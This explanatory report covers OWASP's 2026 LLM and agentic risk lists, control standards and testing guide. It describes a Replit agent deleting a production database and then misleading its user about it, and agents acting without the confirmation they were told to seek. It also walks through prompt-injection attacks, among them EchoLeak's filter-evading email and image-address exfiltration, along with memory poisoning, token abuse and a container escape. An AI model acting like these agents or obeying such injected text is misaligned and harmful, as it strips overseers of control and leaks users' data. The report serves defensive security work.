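Like David C, OWASP puts limiting the damage first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP wants developers to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. For example, the insurer could use ordinary code to cap automatic payments at £200 per customer and send larger claims to an employee. The faint writing might still fool the model, but the loss would be £200 instead of £20,000.

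Sensitive information disclosure means that confidential data reaches somebody through an unauthorised channel. This often happens without an attacker, as when a user pastes personal or financial details into an application that later reveals them to another user.

An LLM application can disclose sensitive information through channels other than its visible answer. Respan lists several in the 2026 entry, including logs, retrieved passages, the model's written reasoning and the values it passes to tools. For example, an insurer might remove medical details from the assistant's answers but store the full claim file in logs that every engineer can read. OWASP wants developers to apply the same classification and redaction rules to every channel.

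Information can leak through channels that contain no confidential text. Many services cache recent work to answer repeated requests faster, so an unusually quick response may reveal that someone else recently submitted the same text. The length of an encrypted answer can also give clues about its content.

Citadelo reports that OWASP now judges the severity of a disclosure by what the recipient can learn from it. An assistant that refuses to name a claimant but describes her as the only dentist in a particular village has disclosed her identity, and a filter that searches for names would miss the disclosure.

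### Agency, suppliers, poisoning, cost and false output

Excessive agency means that an application gives a model more power than its job requires. Citadelo gives the example of a tool that summarises email. The tool has excessive functionality if it can also send messages, excessive permissions if it can send them from any employee's account, and excessive autonomy if it sends them without asking the user. OWASP recommends removing functions the job does not need, running the remaining ones with the user's own permissions, and requiring a person to confirm important actions. It also discourages open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command the model writes.

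The supply chain entry applies to models, datasets and adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that change how an existing model behaves. Developers download adapters from public platforms, some of which also merge models or convert them between formats. An attacker who compromises such a platform can alter a model without changing the developer's code. The 2026 edition also covers approved models that turn out not to be what the developer thought they were. A supplier's description cannot prove what a model file contains, so OWASP recommends digital signatures and hashes.

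Data and model poisoning, explained in the previous section, can also happen after deployment. If any employee can edit the insurer's internal claims guide, someone with no access to the model could still change the rules that the assistant retrieves. The 2026 entry also covers fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour or installs a trigger.

Unbounded consumption arises because a request that costs an attacker little to send can be expensive to answer. Suppose the insurer allows each customer 100 requests an hour and an ordinary request costs it 1p, so that a customer can cost it at most £1 an hour. If a customer finds a request that makes the model reason at length and call several tools, at £2 each time, the same limit allows £200 an hour. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that a malfunctioning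 agent caught in a loop can do the same damage without an attacker. OWASP therefore recommends limiting tokens and spending as well as requests, and cutting off loops automatically. The entry also covers model theft through repeated queries.

Misinformation is false or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence a person or another program. It causes harm when that person or program acts on it. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. If the assistant could change the live system, it might alter working code to fix the supposed vulnerability. OWASP recommends that developers separate generating a claim from acting on it, and check the claim against current, authoritative sources in between.

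### Hidden context, embeddings and unsafe output

The entry on hidden context exposure replaced one that covered only system prompts. Applications also give models descriptions of the available tools, extracts from internal policies and criteria for decisions, none of which the user normally sees. An attacker may get the model to repeat this material, or may infer it from how the model responds to different requests.

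The exposure may be harmless, as when a system prompt only tells an assistant to be polite. But if the insurer's hidden instructions say that claims under £200 need no photograph, a dishonest customer who learns this can submit several claims for £190. Tool descriptions can show an attacker which actions to try to trigger through prompt injection. A password in the system prompt is worse, because whoever extracts it may be able to log in to another system directly. Invicti reports that OWASP's severity scale for this entry runs from informational to critical.

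OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover hidden context. SC Media, in an article produced with the OWASP project, adds that developers should keep credentials out of hidden context and should not rely on it as the only control over who may do what. An instruction such as "only show claims to the customer who made them" is therefore inadequate protection. The application should check the customer's identity in ordinary code and fetch only that customer's claims, so that the model never receives anybody else's. A developer can test a design by asking what would go wrong if the company published the whole context.

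Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the search systems behind RAG and some kinds of model memory. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The application converts a question into an embedding and retrieves the documents whose embeddings are closest. An attacker can write a document whose embedding is close to those of many likely questions, and may be able to reconstruct private text from its embedding. If several companies share one store, a search by one may return another's documents. OWASP lists these weaknesses separately from prompt injection because none of them requires the documents to contain instructions. The main control is to check permissions during retrieval, before any text reaches the model.

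Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. If an attacker gets a model to include a script in its answer, and the application inserts that answer directly into a web page, the reader's browser will run the script as if the developer had written it. Similar mistakes can let model output change a database query or run commands on a server.

The 2026 entry covers two less obvious destinations for model output, terminals and chat applications. Programmers often read model output in a terminal, a text window that interprets certain invisible character sequences as commands, for example to rewrite what is on the screen. Chat applications often display images by fetching them from the address in the model's answer. If an attacker can make the model write an image address that contains confidential data, the application sends that data to the attacker's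 server when it requests the image, without the user clicking anything.

Developers already know most of the remedies because they use them for text that a stranger types into a form. They encode output so that a browser displays it instead of running it, use parameterised queries for databases, and load images only from approved addresses. OWASP extended the entry to insecure code that coding assistants write, where the remedy is to review and test the code before using it.

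This entry fell furthest in 2026, from fifth to tenth. Advait Patel, creator of the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. The lower rank is probably not a good reason for developers to postpone the work, since these controls are cheap and an assessor can check them.

### EchoLeak, an attack that crosses several entries

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

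The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, which helped it get past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. The attacker could also cover many topics in the email to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When the employee later asked about one of those topics, Copilot placed the email in the context window alongside confidential company material. The model followed the instructions and put some of that material into an image address. The employee's software then automatically requested the image through a Microsoft service it trusted, which sent the data to the attacker.

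EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection that led to sensitive information disclosure. The attacker's effort to get the email retrieved falls under vector and embedding weaknesses, and the automatic image request is improper output handling. Some people might add poisoning, since the attacker planted text in a store that the model drew on. Excessive agency is a weaker match, because Copilot read the files with the employee's own permissions, as OWASP recommends.

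A developer could have broken this chain at several points, for example by keeping outsiders' email out of answers that draw on confidential files, or by not automatically loading images whose addresses the model had written. Neither measure depends on the model recognising the attack. A team that gave each entry to a different engineer might miss these defences, because each engineer would see only one part of the chain.

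### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP based the order of the 2023 and 2025 lists on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read these records and that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The other 14% or so did not count towards the ranking. The practitioners' vote made up 75% of the result and the incident data 25%.

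A calculation with invented figures shows what a quarter-weight can do. It assumes that each risk receives two scores out of 100, one from the vote and one from the incident record, and that the combined score is

*C* = 0.75*V* + 0.25*I*

where *V* is the vote score and *I* is the incident score. OWASP's own scales may differ.

| Invented risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
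| A | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 60 |

On the vote alone, the order would be A, B, C. The incident data moves C above B, because C's lead of 70 points on incidents is more than three times B's lead of 10 points on the vote. A remains first despite having almost no incidents, because it leads C by 45 points on the vote and the incident data can overcome a gap of at most 33.

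This fits the project leads' stated aim of using the data to move an entry when the two sources differed sharply, without changing the whole list because of one year of imperfect records. It also suggests that prompt injection could stay first solely because of its vote.

However, the order depends on whether OWASP combined ranks or scores. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks with the same weights, prompt injection would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second on both would have averaged 2 and taken first place. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would probably have taken first place this way. The published order is therefore easier to explain if OWASP combined scores that reflected how far apart the risks were.

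### Do few incidents mean a low risk?

The project leads attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". In their view, organisations work so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. This is plausible, but a low count could also mean that attackers rarely try, or that victims rarely report what happened. The number of recorded incidents depends on all three factors:

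recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone records

The following invented figures all produce the same count.

| Explanation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 5 |
| Few attacks | 20 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Poor reporting | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The incident count alone does not show which of these cases is true. Companies' logs of blocked attempts would show whether attackers are trying. Testers could measure the effect of defences by running the same attacks on an application with and without its protections. If the leads are right, companies that spend little on defence should suffer many more successful attacks than similar companies that spend more. To estimate how many incidents go unreported, researchers could compare public databases with the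 confidential records of insurers or firms that investigate breaches.

Without evidence of this kind, the defence effect is hard to disprove. A high count would have supported a high rank for prompt injection, and the leads interpret a low count as support for it too. The same argument could justify a high rank for almost any risk with few incidents. But Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, in which case successful attacks should be increasing. The defence effect can still be true if attackers often fool models but other controls prevent any serious harm.

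Classification may also be part of the explanation. EchoLeak's one record in the public vulnerability catalogue mentions both command injection and information disclosure, so a classifier choosing one category could reasonably file it under either. If OWASP's classifiers tended to choose the harm over the method, they would have filed many injection attacks under other entries. OWASP could check this by having people label a sample of the records with every entry that applies.

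Misinformation has the opposite gap, since voters put it near the bottom and the incident record put it near the top. It rose two places, which Invicti thinks is probably still too cautious. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by another security vendor, argues that practitioners concentrate on attackers and so overlook failures in which a model was wrong and something else relied on it. It also concludes that these failures are the most expensive, but the reported ranking method does not support that claim because it relies on how often incidents appear, not on what they cost.

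The gap may also reflect the choice of databases. A database of AI harms includes false output whether or not anyone attacked the system, while security practitioners may have voted on what they regard as security risks. OWASP could test this by publishing the ranking from each database separately. If misinformation ranks high only in the harm database, the gap may come more from different views of what belongs on a security list than from different estimates of how often models give false answers.

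Public databases are selective in other ways. Vulnerability databases record flaws that researchers find in products, including flaws like EchoLeak that no attacker is known to have used, so some of the 7,714 records are incidents only in a loose sense. Researchers pay more attention to widely used products than to a company's internal assistant, and a company that discovers a leak in its own tool may have no reason to publish it. The project leads respond to such doubts by giving the data a low weight. They write that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners.

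Practitioners' judgement may also be biased, because many of them work for companies that sell protection against the risks they rank. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors in September, including F5 and WitnessAI, and Palo Alto Networks described itself as a contributor to the list. Wilson is the chief AI and product officer of Exabeam, a security company. This does not show that anyone distorted the ranking, and people who defend applications for a living are likely to know the risks well. Wilson presents the incident data as a test of the community's expertise. It may also limit commercial influence, since a vendor can vote for the risk its product addresses but cannot easily fill public databases with incidents. However, the incident data is a weak check because it makes up only a quarter of the weight.

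The difference between, say, fourth and fifth place therefore means little. The evidence is strongest for sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, where practitioners' judgments match the incident record. The case for taking prompt injection seriously depends more on how models work than on the number of incidents.

### Limiting what a fooled model can reach

The project leads open the 2026 edition by advising developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the rest of the application so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that the reason is that nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to hostile input, but ordinary code can enforce the same permissions every time. He recommends giving a model credentials that give access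 only to what it needs, expire quickly and can be cancelled.

In the insurer's application, the assistant might propose a payment, but separate code would carry it out. Whatever the model had written earlier, that code would check at the moment of payment that the claim exists and belongs to the customer in the conversation, and that the amount is below the limit. The assistant would have access to one customer's file at a time, so an attacker who took complete control of the model could not copy the whole database.

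Mend.io points out that a company must first know which models it uses, including any that teams installed without telling anyone, and what each can access. It also argues that a model's vendor should not check that model's output, since the checks may share the model's blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checking, so it benefits from this conclusion. The concern is still reasonable when the check is another model, though it matters less when the check is a fixed payment limit.

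Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, a software company, agrees with the advice in principle but fears that companies will respond by adding more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves differently each time it runs, so nobody can inspect all of its behaviour beforehand. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. He also objects to the high rank of excessive agency, because an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security faults. His argument is stronger for work that a company can undo, such as a proposed code change, than for payments, deletions and leaks, where detecting the failure afterwards may be too late.

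Limiting a model's access reduces the damage from misinformation and disclosure less than it reduces the damage from unauthorised actions. A model can give a customer false advice about an insurance policy without exceeding its permissions. If the developer leaves confidential details in the context, the model may also reveal them to users who are not authorised to see them.

### Working with changing editions

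Eight of the ten entries have a different number in the 2026 edition. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is now Unbounded Consumption. If the insurer's 2025 test report contains the line "LLM06: no findings", a manager reading it beside the new list might conclude that testers had checked the spending limits, when they had checked the assistant's permissions. OWASP includes the year in its identifiers, as in LLM06:2026, and Respan recommends recording the edition with every finding.

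The 2025 edition is still available to download, and according to Respan, the older project page on OWASP's main website now archives the 2023 list and directs readers elsewhere for the current one. A buyer who asks for testing against "the OWASP LLM Top 10" should therefore state the year. Summaries of the new edition are not always reliable. Invicti calls Excessive Agency's rise of three places the biggest on the list, but Unbounded Consumption rose four.

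The 2025 edition had links to other frameworks in each entry. OWASP replaced them in 2026 with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks:

- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems
- MITRE ATT&CK, its counterpart for conventional computer systems
- MITRE's CWE
- the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing the risks of AI in an organisation
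- NIST AI 600-1, which applies that framework to generative AI
- OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications
- OWASP's GenAI Data Security guidance
- the AI Controls Matrix, a set of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association
- OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a method for rating severity

The appendix gives the version of each framework, so a reader can tell which text OWASP compared. An insurer that organises its security work around the NIST framework can use the appendix to find where prompt injection fits. But a link between two entries means only that they cover related matters, and completing the work under one does not satisfy the other. The mappings will also go out of date as the nine frameworks change, so a team should check the version numbers before relying on the mappings.

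## The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications and models that act

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is an awareness list of risks in systems where a model acts through tools. OWASP released it on 9 December 2025, although its title gives the year as 2026. In the announcement post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain that OWASP had already written about excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into the security of agents.

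Tools, lasting memory and the ability to affect other systems distinguish the applications in the agentic list from those in the LLM list. A person or another program may act on the output of a model that lacks them, but an agent's output can itself start a payment or delete a file. Aikido, a security vendor, adds that agents combine tools, plugins and other agents while running, so a developer cannot review the whole system beforehand.

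According to TrustThink's catalogue entry *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025), the list is for security teams, AI engineers, architects and governance leaders who build or deploy agents in production. Hundreds of people contributed, and the reviewers included Apostol Vassilev, co-author of the NIST taxonomy, and staff from the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

| Code | Entry | What goes wrong | Closest entry in the 2026 LLM list |
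|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile text gives the agent a new objective | Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Excessive Agency |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | Excessive Agency |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a hostile tool, prompt or outside agent | Supply Chain |
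| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Improper Output Handling |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in memory affects later tasks | Data and Model Poisoning |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody forges, alters or repeats messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through others | None |
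| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful on the agent's advice | Misinformation |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting | None |

The last column is a rough comparison and not OWASP's own mapping.

### Hijacked goals, misused tools and borrowed identities

A goal hijack begins as indirect prompt injection, sometimes through another agent's output. The agent may then plan many steps towards the attacker's goal, whereas a chatbot would give one bad answer. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, describes a variant of EchoLeak in which a request to summarise an email thread leads the agent to collect earlier emails and attachments and send them outside the company.

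Rogue agents also pursue the wrong goal, sometimes when no attacker is involved. In OWASP's example, a coding agent from the software company Replit invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Sotiropoulos cites an OpenAI paper that connects false answers to an emphasis on always giving an answer.

Tool misuse is hard to catch because the agent may be permitted to take each step. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts commands in ordinary language, such as a request to clean up old items and summarise the result. An attacker's message leads the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them and emails the affected data to an outside address. The agent had permission to delete records and send email, so a permission check would not flag either action.

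Identity and privilege abuse involves authority that the agent should never have had. Agents often hand tasks to one another and may pass an access token along with them. In one of Sotiropoulos's scenarios, a coding assistant's powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker who can only talk to the second agent gets that agent to make a private code repository public. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses real authority on behalf of somebody who has none. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by one of the list's reviewers, mentions that agents can also retain privileges in memory. Sotiropoulos recommends limiting each token to one workflow and checking authorisation again during that workflow.

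An agent that runs code gives an attacker a more direct way to compromise the machine it runs on. In a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security, Auto-GPT, an early agent, read a web page that told it to download and run a script. The script started inside a container, an isolated environment meant to protect the rest of the machine, but escaped by exploiting mistakes in the setup.

### Corrupted memory, suppliers and other agents

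The LLM list already mentions injected instructions that survive in saved notes, but the agentic list gives them a separate entry, partly because agents depend heavily on memory. In an attack on Google's Gemini, text planted in the model's long-term memory was still causing wrong answers and attacker-influenced behaviour weeks later. Sotiropoulos notes that developers increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model. This moves a risk from a controlled training process into the running system. For example, a company might restrict access to its fine-tuning data to three trusted employees while letting any incoming email write to its agent's memory.

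Suppliers are also harder to check. The developer of an ordinary application can inspect its libraries before release, but an agent may load new tools while running, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools and data. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker manipulates the metadata that a GitHub tool reads, so that the tool's output suggests further actions, which the agent carries out with its own credentials. He recommends pinning each tool to a known version, requiring a signed list of components and isolating third-party tools.

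When several agents work together, an attacker may be able to register a fake one by copying a real agent's description. The other agents then send it instructions, which the attacker can read or change. Digital signatures help against this attack, but not against a cascading failure, in which an authentic message contains false information. Sotiropoulos imagines a detection agent that mistakes normal traffic for an attack. The defensive agents downstream accept the alert and shut down the company's network. Rate limits and barriers between groups of agents can contain the damage.

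### Misplaced human trust

Human-Agent Trust Exploitation deserves more attention than its ninth place suggests, because it undermines human approval, one of the main controls for excessive agency. In Sotiropoulos's scenario, an attacker tampers with the memory an assistant uses to check payments against company policy. The assistant then tells a finance employee that a supplier payment meets the policy, and the employee, who sees only what the assistant reports, approves a fraudulent payment.

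Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks", yet they name a case for only six. The four without one are identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and human trust. EchoLeak, their case for goal hijacking, was discovered by researchers and had no known victims. The evidence is therefore thinner for multi-agent systems than for a single agent with tools.

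### From drafting refunds to paying them

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that reads complaints and drafts replies, including refund offers. An employee reads each draft, checks the order and makes the payment. The assistant could still reveal another customer's address or misstate the refund policy, and hidden text in a complaint could distort a draft. The LLM list covers all these risks.

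The shop then connects the assistant to its payment system and has it keep notes on each customer. The assistant can issue refunds of up to £50 by itself but must ask an employee to approve larger ones.

| Agentic risk | What could happen | Control to add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hidden text in a complaint tells the assistant to pay | Code checks that the order exists, belongs to this customer and has no earlier refund |
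| Tool misuse | A fraudster opens many accounts and claims £49 on each | A daily limit on total refunds |
| Identity abuse | The assistant's payment credential also allows transfers to any bank account | A credential that can only return money to the card that paid |
| Memory poisoning | A customer's message adds "pre-approved for refunds" to the notes | A separate record of approvals that only employees can change |
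| Misplaced trust | An employee approves £400 because the assistant claims to have checked a photograph | An approval screen that shows the photograph and the order |

The daily limit matters because the limit on each refund does not restrict the total. If the fraudster obtained 300 refunds of £49 in one night, the shop would lose £14,700 without any refund exceeding the £50 limit. A daily limit of £1,000 would stop the fraudster after 20 refunds.

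Supply chain risk also applies if the shop connects to its payment system through a third-party tool. The entries on failures between agents would apply if a second agent reordered stock based on the refund records. Developers can practise on FinBot, which OWASP (2026) describes as a simulated financial service where several agents have access to real tools.

The list's central principle is "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than the older principle of least privilege, which limits what a program can access. Even if the shop restricted the payment credential as much as possible, it would still have to decide whether the assistant should approve £50 refunds on its own.

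It makes sense to keep excessive agency on the LLM list, because a team can introduce this design fault before it thinks of its product as an agent. The shop takes that risk when it connects the payment system, while its developers still regard the product as an LLM application and may have no reason to consult a list about agents. The agentic list divides the consequences into separate entries because an overly powerful credential and a fraudster with many accounts need different controls.

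### Eight incidents from early 2026

OWASP also publishes round-ups of security incidents involving generative AI. The first of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April, and OWASP cautions that it is not exhaustive. Claw Times (2026), a news site, reports that OWASP mapped each of the eight incidents in it to both the 2025 LLM list and the agentic list. These mappings show only that each list had an entry relevant to every incident, and the agentic list explains some of the incidents much better than others.

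The agentic list is most useful for describing a weakness in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that researchers found an agent with overly broad default permissions could extract credentials and use them to reach other cloud resources. The entry on Identity and Privilege Abuse closely matches this weakness. For GrafanaGhost, an indirect prompt injection that could leak data from the monitoring software Grafana, the LLM list's entries on injection and disclosure already cover most of the problem.

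Three incidents resembled conventional software security failures. A breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI laboratories, involved compromised versions of LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to models. The second combined a leak of source code from Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with a malware campaign. In the third, attackers exploited a known flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, to run their own code. Checking suppliers and applying patches quickly would address much of this, whichever list is used.

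Neither list describes accidents as well. AHEAD's *When Your Agent Goes Rogue* (2026) describes what appear to be two of the eight. In the first, an agent at Meta posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum without asking the engineer who had prompted it. Another employee followed the advice and exposed company and user data to unauthorised engineers for two hours. In the second, Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that her agent had deleted about 200 emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Its context window had filled up during the work.

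OWASP's entry on human trust nearly covers the first accident, but it is written for cases in which an attacker exploits that trust. Rogue Agents is probably the closest entry for the second, though it suggests something more unusual than an agent failing to follow a safety instruction. Ordinary code could have required Yue's confirmation before each deletion, regardless of what remained in the context window.

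A breach of Mexican government agencies fits the OWASP categories worst. Attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits, and exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. According to Claw Times, OWASP classified the breach as excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. But the agencies had not given a model too much power. The attackers were using the models themselves to attack government systems. Neither list has an entry for this, so an agency could follow both fully and remain just as exposed to such an attack.

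The agentic list covers, in general terms, the 2026 cases in which AI developers' own agents reached outside systems without authorisation, mainly through its entries on tool misuse, identity abuse and rogue agents.

OWASP's round-up of incidents from July to September 2026 uses the new LLM list, so its LLM codes do not match those in the first round-up.

### The Agent Control Standard

The shop can learn about the risk of tool misuse from the Top 10, but it still needs a way to stop a payment. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* specifies hooks, which are points where an agent platform lets other software intervene, and a way to enforce policies through them while the agent is running. For example, before each refund, a hook could send the amount and order number to a policy that allows or blocks the payment. Since the specification is meant to work across platforms, the shop could keep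 its policy if it moved the assistant to another platform.

Such a policy could also depend on what the agent has already done. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a token for the messaging service Slack. Using the token to post a meeting summary may be safe until the agent reads a confidential document. Conventional access control checks only whether the token may be used with Slack, so its decision doesn't change after the agent reads the document.

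BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* lists three layers in ACS. Instrument enforces policies, Trace records what agents do, and Inspect keeps an inventory of them. Pillar Security, a vendor and founding contributor to ACS, says the Top 10 catalogues how agents fail, while ACS standardises how a defender intervenes.

ACS is at an early stage. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* (2026) reports that its developers launched it in May 2026, and OWASP announced the donation in September. Pillar Security's post concerns version 0.1.0. The specification is free to use under an open-source licence. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* reports that the developers were still seeking participants at launch, including the companies that make agent platforms.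 The developers need those companies to provide hooks in their platforms, because a policy cannot stop anything without them.

ACS provides a way to enforce a policy. Despite its name, it is also not a standard for verifying that agents are safe, because the policy may be bad. For example, the shop could use ACS to enforce a refund limit of £5,000 without error, even though that limit is too high.

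### The agentic maturity framework

OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, published on 3 June 2026, is for organisations deciding whether their oversight is adequate for the agents they use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes a grid with two scales. One has six levels of adoption:

- AT0: tools that employees use without approval
- AT1: assistants that a vendor fully controls
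- AT2: AI platforms connected to the organisation's data
- AT3: agents that employees configure without writing code
- AT4: agents that write and run code
- AT5: agents that the organisation builds itself

The other scale has four levels of governance. At Level 0, the organisation has not recognised that agents bring risks of their own. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects without defined limits. At Level 2, it adds formal policies, a named owner and human approval for important decisions, but monitors agents only periodically. At Level 3, it monitors agents continuously, can stop them and enforces its rules automatically.

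Green cells in the grid mark combinations where governance matches the agents in use, yellow cells mark possible gaps, and red cells mark deployments without adequate governance. An organisation with a mismatch can invest in controls designed for agents or reduce what its agents may do. If the shop built its refund assistant itself but never defined the assistant's limits, the shop would be at AT5 and Level 1. It could improve its monitoring and policies, or return the assistant to drafting letters until it had done so. The Top 10 does not support this kind of decision because it describes risks but does not cover whether a particular organisation can manage them.

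The model is new and fairly coarse. Its six levels include no separate level for multi-agent systems, although two Top 10 entries cover failures between agents. The levels also don't measure danger directly, since an employee's unapproved tool at AT0 could be more powerful than an approved assistant at AT1. In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme objects that the model does not record who validated a claimed level. A supplier could therefore assign itself Level 3, and a customer would still have to ask for evidence.

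### Whether two lists clarify or fragment

The argument for a second list is that agents need different controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion piece, argues that agents bring distinct operational risks. The refund example partly supports this, since the daily limit and the redesigned approval screen follow more naturally from the agentic entries than from the broad advice on excessive agency. A separate list also lets a team whose assistant only drafts letters ignore entries on forged messages between agents.

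Seven of the ten agentic entries closely resemble entries on the LLM list. If a tester hides an instruction in a complaint and the assistant pays a refund, one engineer might record prompt injection and excessive agency, while another might record goal hijack and tool misuse. A manager who adds up the reports could then count one problem as four. OWASP (2025) called the first agentic entry "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in a press release on the same day that Sotiropoulos and colleagues called it "Agent Goal Hijack", so the entry's code is a safer reference than its name.

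Sotiropoulos said at OWASP's June summit that repeatedly giving people guidance imposes a "cognitive tax". OWASP has since released a crosswalk between its guidance and other frameworks, which helps readers find related entries but adds another document to keep up to date.

Having two lists seems to make things clearer when a team uses the LLM list for every application and adds the agentic list once the model can act. If separate teams each complete one list, the work becomes fragmented. The shop can avoid this by keeping a single record for each way the assistant could cause harm, which includes the codes from both lists and names one person responsible for the fix.

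## The OWASP AI Testing Guide and testing for trustworthiness

The OWASP AI Testing Guide is a collection of 32 tests for AI systems. Some look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, while others look for faults that occur without an attacker, such as biased decisions and invented facts. The Top 10 lists identify prompt injection as a risk, and teams can use the guide to test whether their own applications are vulnerable to it.

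OWASP (2025) published version 1 of the AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025 for software developers, architects, data analysts, researchers, auditors and risk officers. Marco Morana and Matteo Meucci had written a first draft between April and June. Version 1 appears to be the current edition, because the project page announces no later release, though OWASP promises regular updates. The guide is 13 days older than the agentic list. Three of its tests concern what an agent may do, but none of their names suggests that they cover forged messages between agents or cascading failures. The guide draws on the 2025 edition of the LLM list.

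The guide's central claim is that "Security is not sufficient, AI Trustworthiness is the real objective". *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025*, Kumar's post for a training company, divides trustworthiness into security, privacy and responsible AI. Morana's own page, *The OWASP AI Testing Guide*, describes the work more narrowly, as help with managing security risks.

The guide works more like a testing guide than a verification standard, although OWASP calls it a standard. A tester finishes with findings and suggested remedies. Deciding whether those findings are acceptable is a separate step, and for many of the tests it is the harder one.

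### Four layers and 32 tests

The guide has four layers. The application layer covers prompts, interfaces and the logic around the model. The model layer covers the model's behaviour and resistance to attack. The infrastructure layer covers the pipelines and servers that build and run the system, and the data layer covers the data's quality, privacy and origin.

OWASP's repository contains 32 tests: 14 application tests, 7 model tests, 6 infrastructure tests and 5 data tests. Some summaries give a total of 44. One of these is mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions that lets an AI agent carry out the tests, although its own diagram adds up to 32.

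The table sorts the tests by whether a failure needs an attacker. This grouping is a judgement based mainly on the tests' names and does not come from OWASP.

| Layer | Usually needs an attacker | Can happen either way | Needs no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application (APP) | 01 Prompt injection, 02 Indirect prompt injection, 05 Unsafe outputs, 07 Prompt disclosure, 08 Embedding manipulation, 09 Model extraction | 03 Sensitive data leak, 04 Input leakage, 06 Agentic behaviour limits, 12 Toxic output | 10 Content bias, 11 Hallucinations, 13 Over-reliance on AI, 14 Explainability and interpretability |
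| Model (MOD) | 01 Evasion, 02 Runtime model poisoning, 03 Poisoned training sets, 04 Membership inference, 05 Inversion | None | 06 Robustness to new data, 07 Goal alignment |
| Infrastructure (INF) | 01 Supply chain tampering, 05 Fine-tuning poisoning, 06 Model theft during development | 02 Resource exhaustion, 03 Plugin boundary violations, 04 Capability misuse | None |
| Data (DAT) | 02 Runtime exfiltration | 01 Training data exposure | 03 Dataset diversity and coverage, 04 Harmful content in data, 05 Data minimisation and consent |
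| Total | 15 | 8 | 9 |

The clearest addition that trustworthiness testing makes is the nine tests in the last column, which a conventional security team would probably skip because their failures don't involve a break-in. The eight tests in the middle column also add to security testing. For example, a security tester might check for input leakage by trying to trick the model into repeating another user's message, but a badly configured cache can cause the same leak without any trickery.

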